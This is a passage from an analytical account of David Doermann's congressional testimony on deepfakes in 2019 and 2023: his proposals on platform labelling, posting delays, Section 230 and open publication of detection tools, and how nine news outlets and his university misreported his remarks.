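Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, had found labels on 169 of 516 posts, and every platform except Instagram had improved since. Some failures began with the tool that generated the content. Meta, for example, did not seem to attach the industry's standard provenance data to its images and videos. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

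These cases were easy because the material came from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. A forger would choose software that leaves no mark, so a platform needs its own detection to catch forgeries. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026), a marketing guide, reports that YouTube began in 2026 to label some photorealistic AI content that uploaders had not disclosed, but it gives no error rate.

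Doermann wanted labels to warn people about content that was not what it was presented as, whereas the labels now in use show that AI made or altered something. A harmless AI cartoon gets one, but the slowed Pelosi video would not, nor would an old tornado photograph that someone passed off as new.

### Pressure on social media companies

Doermann's third written proposal was to keep up the pressure on companies until they realised that the abuse of their platforms was "not acceptable". He wrote that they had to do all they could to address present problems and stop things getting worse. He did not say what should happen if they refused.

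Representative Peter Welch asked the witnesses whether the law should treat platforms as publishers again, with an editorial function and a reasonable standard of care. Doermann thought it was too late, saying "the horse has sort of left the gate on this." Clark agreed, arguing that people would set up new platforms to evade the rules.

Citron had a narrower plan. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of what their users post. She would keep that protection only for a service "that engages in reasonable content moderation practices". A court would judge the service's general conduct, not its decision on a single video. In her *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019), she argued that platforms could otherwise ignore even deepfakes they knew were causing immediate harm. Victims struggled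 to find lawyers because the people who make deepfakes seldom have money to pay damages.

Doermann's answer addressed Welch's question about publishers, not this plan. When Welch turned to Citron's amendment, Citron broke in to explain that she did not want platforms to be strictly liable as publishers. Welch then moved on to Clark, and Doermann never gave an opinion on conditional immunity. Twitter did, telling ABC News that Section 230 protected public conversation and strengthened its ability to moderate.

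Nunes objected to the filters that any such standard would encourage. He said that conservatives got banned more often than Democrats, and that everything depended on "who is building the filter". Citron replied that the test should be whether a video was a harmful, false impersonation, regardless of ideology. Nunes said that this left the meaning of "reasonable" open, and she answered that courts settle that question in every negligence case. Clark suggested open technical standards that outside scientists could audit. These might show fairly whether a video is synthetic, but auditing a detector doesn't resolve Nunes's worry about which videos companies would choose to remove. Nunes offered no figures for his claim about bans. There is some evidence of another bias, as Overton told the 2023 hearing that in early studies, detectors made more errors on videos of people of colour.

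Citron's view that the Pelosi video should have been taken down alarmed Himes. He distinguished the Russians posting such a video from *Mad* magazine doing it as satire, and defended the long tradition of mocking politicians "who richly deserve being satirized". He had no time left for an answer. Citron's written testimony does exempt parody and satire, but an exemption is hard to build into software because the same file can be a joke on the page where it first appears and a deception after someone reposts it without the context. Doermann made nearly the same point to Castro when he described innocent posts that others later use for a different message. Himes's objection is therefore strongest against removal and automatic filtering, since labels and checking tools leave the joke in place.

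The one firm duty Congress has since imposed on platforms concerns intimate images, where satire is rarely an issue. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the people shown, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. For labelling, the United States relied on persuasion for years, and Indicator measured the results. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has an interest in saying so, but Instagram's 14 per cent result supports his view.

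### Open publication

Representative Chris Stewart asked whether "the algorithms that create deepfakes" should be open-source. Doermann first addressed detection, saying, "We made a conscious decision to make the MediFor program open." He mentioned a workshop on it at a computer vision conference later that month. He acknowledged that adversaries would learn from the research, but argued that they would learn anyway.

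Doermann then said that "these types of things need to be open-source", and that creating fakes used the same deep learning technology. He may have been endorsing open generators or only open detectors. Stewart took this as an answer to his own question and asked whether the reason was that people would get access regardless. Doermann added that people also needed to use the tools to educate themselves. Stewart accepted the first reason with some hesitation.

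Publishing a detector lets journalists use it and scientists find its mistakes, but it also lets forgers practise evading it. Doermann accepted that drawback in 2019. In 2023 he was more pessimistic, saying that every time researchers released a tool, adversaries could use AI to cover up the trace evidence.

The argument that people will get a deepfake generator anyway is convincing only once that generator is public, so it does not show that a developer should release a new one. Clark had told the committee in his opening statement that OpenAI was considering different ways to release its technology, because science depends on openness but some results might need more care. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that authenticates images, told the 2023 hearing that open-source models were used to make many of the pornographic deepfakes. Doermann called the technology "a genie that is out of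 the bottle" and thought legislation was the best remedy.

California's *AB 853* is a compromise. From 2027, websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that omits the required disclosures. Developers can still publish their models, though a determined user may be able to remove the code that adds the disclosures.

Congress supported work on detecting deepfakes soon after the 2019 hearing. That December's defence authorisation act allowed the Director of National Intelligence to award up to $5 million in prizes for technology that automatically detects manipulated media. It also ordered a report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes. A year later, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act directed the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support research on synthetic media and on standards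 for studying it. Neither law required platforms to screen or label content.

### His return to Congress in 2023

For the November 2023 hearing, Doermann reused parts of his 2019 statement, including the passage about a race between manipulators and detectors and the hope that leaders would set an example. He still held technology companies responsible for detecting deepfakes on their platforms, and at the hearing he again urged them to share what they learned, as they did in cybersecurity. But while he had written in 2019 that the race "may never be won", he now described it, as far as the harm was concerned, as one "we will likely never win".

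His main addition was a request that Congress legislate against the misuse of deepfakes and strengthen privacy and consent rules, so that nobody could use a person's face or voice without permission. He also asked for research funding and media literacy lessons in schools. His prepared remarks no longer mentioned warning labels, a delay before posting, open publication or checking tools for individuals.

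He also told the subcommittee that detecting and removing generated content could no longer solve the problem. When Representative Eric Burlison asked about the technology, Doermann pointed to the platforms' financial incentives. They sell advertising on clicks, he said, and if the content is legal and nobody can hold them responsible, "it makes it very difficult to convince them to do anything". Citron had made much the same argument to the Intelligence Committee four years earlier.

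## How the press and his university reported the testimony

Nine news accounts from the days after the hearing quote or paraphrase Doermann. They are a sample of the coverage, so they can show how particular remarks changed in the retelling but not how often reporters made mistakes about what he said.

The House Intelligence Committee's transcript is the natural standard for checking these accounts, but it contains errors. Representative Sewell asks how close researchers are to detecting "defects" (presumably "deepfakes"), and Citron discusses what "law canon" (presumably "law can and") should do. Doermann is quoted as saying "there is certain orders of magnitude more manipulators than detectors". C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, quotes him as saying "certainly", which is surely right, since his written statement uses the same word. A difference of a word or two from the transcript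 is therefore weak evidence that an account misquoted him, but several accounts changed what he was proposing or what he feared.

### The 2020 election

Associated Press' *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) was probably the most widely read wire report, since other outlets reprint the agency's stories. Fox 5 in New York and the Southeast Missourian both ran it. It said experts had explained how hard it would be to stop deepfakes from interfering in the 2020 election, then quoted Doermann: "We don't have a general solution."

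Doermann said that to Representative Carson, who had asked whether journalists and fact-checkers would have the tools to check footage before reporting on it. The exchange was not about elections. A shorter version, the Associated Press's *Lawmakers say doctored videos pose national security threat* (2019), mentioned the election in its first sentence and did not mention Doermann.

Other outlets also focused on the threat to elections. CBS News' *House holds hearing on "deepfakes" and artificial intelligence amid national security concerns* opened with the threat to "the U.S. election system". C4ISRNET described the challenge as combating deepfakes before the 2020 vote. Beavers had cited warnings about the presidential election in The Hill before the hearing, in a preview of it.

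This was a fair description of the hearing, but not of Doermann's testimony. Schiff had asked the room to imagine a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, and Watts wanted a plan for a fake video about voting systems breaking down on election day. Doermann did not use the word "election" in his written statement or his recorded remarks. Right after questioning him about detection, Sewell asked what campaigns should do before 2020, but she put that question to Watts and Citron. The closest Doermann came to the subject was writing of "a serious threat to democracy", in a sentence about people dismissing genuine recordings.

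Doermann's university went further than the press. The subheading of University at Buffalo's *AI expert David Doermann to testify Thursday before Congress on deepfakes* (2019), published six days before the hearing, attributed to him the view that deepfakes could disrupt the 2020 election. In the release's only quotation from him, he called the technology an increasingly serious national security threat and did not mention elections. He may well have made the point about the election to the press office.

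The release also said that "officials and lawmakers" worried that people would use deepfakes to "influence upcoming elections and spread false information". On 19 July, University at Buffalo's *AI expert David Doermann tells Congress ‘deepfakes’ threaten elections* (2019) attributed the same phrase to Doermann's testimony. The page supports its headline with nine quotations from his opening statement, but none of them mentions elections. Someone appears to have reused the background paragraph from June and changed the speaker.

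The University at Buffalo's later summary was more accurate. *UB AI expert David Doermann testifies before Congress on threat of deepfakes* (2023) describes the 2019 testimony simply as a warning about the dangers of deepfakes and other synthetic media.

### The broadcast delay

Doermann cited broadcasters' 7- and 15-second delays only as a precedent. Courthouse News' *Tackling the 'Deep Fake,' House Grasps for Solution to Doctored Videos* (2019) reported that "Doerman" had suggested "a 7- or 15-second delay to video posted online". Packt Hub, a technology publisher's blog, gave the delay as 10 to 15 seconds, applied it to all videos, and wrote that platforms must be pressured to adopt it.

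Doermann was partly responsible for this reading. Just after giving the broadcasting examples, he said that social media "should instill these types of things, to delay", and a listener could take "these types of things" to mean delays of that length. But the altered version makes him look foolish. Packt Hub said that the pause would let fact-checkers decide whether a video was authentic, and a few paragraphs later reported, without remarking on the mismatch, that detection took 15 to 20 minutes.

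CBS reported that Doermann wanted a delay but left out its length in seconds and, more importantly, its purpose. CBS ended the quotation before his next point, that platforms could use the time to decide whether to label a post. The University at Buffalo then copied the truncated quotation and CBS's election framing into a press digest, *House holds hearing on "deepfakes" and artificial intelligence* (2019).

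Ferran and Gallagher of ABC News came closest to what Doermann meant. They described a delay that would allow "some initial verification" before publication, quoted his comparison with the companies' efforts against child pornography and human trafficking, and reported Twitter's objection. "Verification" is a little stronger than deciding on a label, but it conveys his idea. They also accurately reported his remark about the high school student, including that making the fake would take all night.

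### Sharing a decision, or pulling a video down

CBS made a more serious change to his comparison with malware. Doermann told Representative Himes that companies could link copies of the same video, "make a decision and then share it with everyone", as they already do with malicious software. In CBS's version, companies would link "verifiable audio and video" and make a decision about "pulling it down".

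CBS overstated Doermann's position on removal, the most disputed question of the morning. In the answer CBS paraphrased, he talked about giving human reviewers a report, putting up a warning where there was doubt, and passing the result on. He did not oppose removal, and he had called for automated filtering in his opening statement.

CBS also put the malware remark right after the one about delaying posts and introduced it with "Doermann went on", though he had made it earlier, to a different member. In that order, the two remarks read like a single plan to hold posts back and then delete them.

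The next quotation, "We're protecting our front door," is misleading in another way. According to the transcript, Doermann was saying that the door was already protected against malware and that "we need to protect our front door from images and video as well". Without the second half, he seems to be saying that the defence he wanted already existed.

None of this looks deliberately slanted. The same article has Clark warning of an "undercover" threat to journalism, where the transcript has "undercovered", and changes Citron's "trust decay" to "truth decay", which are mistakes someone would make when typing quickly while listening. CBS also wrote that President Trump had shared the slowed Pelosi video, the same error Beavers had made that morning.

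*The Register*'s *AI is not the cause, it's an accelerant* (2019) misquotes Doermann twice. It quotes him as saying "The problem won't go away", words that are not in the transcript, although he did say something similar when he compared fakes to spam and malware. It also joins two separate sentences into one quotation, which ends with a call for platforms to realise how people are using them. Doermann actually complained that the way people misused the platforms was "unacceptable".

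CBS, Courthouse News and The Register all quoted Doermann's line about a lie getting halfway around the world before the truth has its shoes on, but none of them mentioned that he had introduced it as an old adage.

The Deseret News, in Salt Lake City, gave the fullest account of his recommendations: tools for checking content, detection before posting, labels and pressure on social media companies. The account was mostly faithful, but it reported that people should use tools "rather than relying on government and social media platforms". Doermann had said "relying completely". Without "completely", he seems to want individuals to take over a job that he presses the companies to do a few sentences later.

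### Whether detection worked

The Associated Press accurately quoted Doermann as saying there was no general solution, but it left out the sentence just before, in which he reminded Carson that "we have point solutions". Without that sentence, a reader of the wire report would conclude that nothing worked.

The report then quoted Doermann's comparison to a cat-and-mouse game, which Himes had made first, and explained that the technology for making fakes improves as detection does. Doermann himself had been more specific, saying that forgers would "move on to covering up their trace evidence".

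Packt Hub made the opposite mistake, presenting Doermann's mixed answer to Sewell as optimistic instead of hopeless. It reported him as saying that "currently we have enough solutions to detect a fake video", when he had said there were *point* solutions for fakes from particular software.

Packt Hub also reported that Doermann wanted the algorithms for *making* deepfakes to be open-source, though the transcript leaves unclear which algorithms he meant. It quoted him as saying that companies were "starting to make these types of things". The transcript has "take" instead of "make", which would fit companies adopting detection tools and weakens Packt Hub's reading, though the stenographer could also have misheard the word.

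Defense One's *Fight Deepfakes with Cyberweapons and Sanctions, Experts Tell Congress* reported that software could already determine whether a given video or image was a deepfake, but that doing so across a platform the size of Facebook was difficult. This is almost exactly what Doermann told Sewell. The article also made clear that flagged content could stay up with a disclaimer. Its headline is less accurate, because the article shows that only Watts recommended cyberweapons and sanctions.

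C4ISRNET gave the most space to MediFor and printed the longest version of the high school student remark, but it did not report how well detection worked. It added that, the day after the hearing, researchers at Adobe and the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored by MediFor, announced a way to detect pictures edited with Photoshop's Face Aware Liquify, a feature for adjusting and exaggerating facial features. This method is a good example of a point solution, though the article does not call it one.

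### What the reports left out

The table shows which of six remarks or ideas each account attributed to Doermann, whether or not it got them right.

| Account | High school student | Lie and truth adage | Race or cat-and-mouse | Delay | Warning labels | Some detection works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press (longer report) | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| CBS News | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
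| Ferran and Gallagher, ABC News | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Courthouse News | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| C4ISRNET | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Defense One | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| The Register | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Deseret News | – | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Packt Hub | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

Seven of the nine accounts used at least one of the short, vivid lines in the first three columns. Defense One and Packt Hub used none of them, and were the only two to report that some detection already worked. With so few accounts that could be a coincidence, but a reporter with room for one or two sentences from a witness will naturally choose the line about the student or the one about cat and mouse over a qualified answer about software.

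None of the nine mentioned the danger that Doermann said "kept me up at night" at DARPA, a fabricated event that leads to unrest or retaliation. This omission is odd because he closed his opening statement with that danger and described it in quotable terms. Perhaps it did not fit a story about doctored videos of politicians. The nine also left out his view that some cases would stay unresolved after experts had tried everything, which is easier to understand because he said it in the last exchange of a session that had run for more than two hours.

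An undated feature by the University at Buffalo did quote the passage, from his written statement, but changed its subject to elections. The feature first describes how manipulators could disrupt future elections and says that "precisely this possibility" worries Doermann. It then quotes his fear that adversaries would "synthesize entire events with minimal effort" and his remark that the day was not far off, but omits the sentence between them, which explains what he was afraid of.

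C4ISRNET credited the phrase "liar's dividend" to Citron alone, while Courthouse News also named Robert Chesney, as Citron had done at the hearing. Neither outlet mentioned that Doermann had also raised the danger it describes, but he had done so only in writing, so reporters could not have heard it at the hearing.
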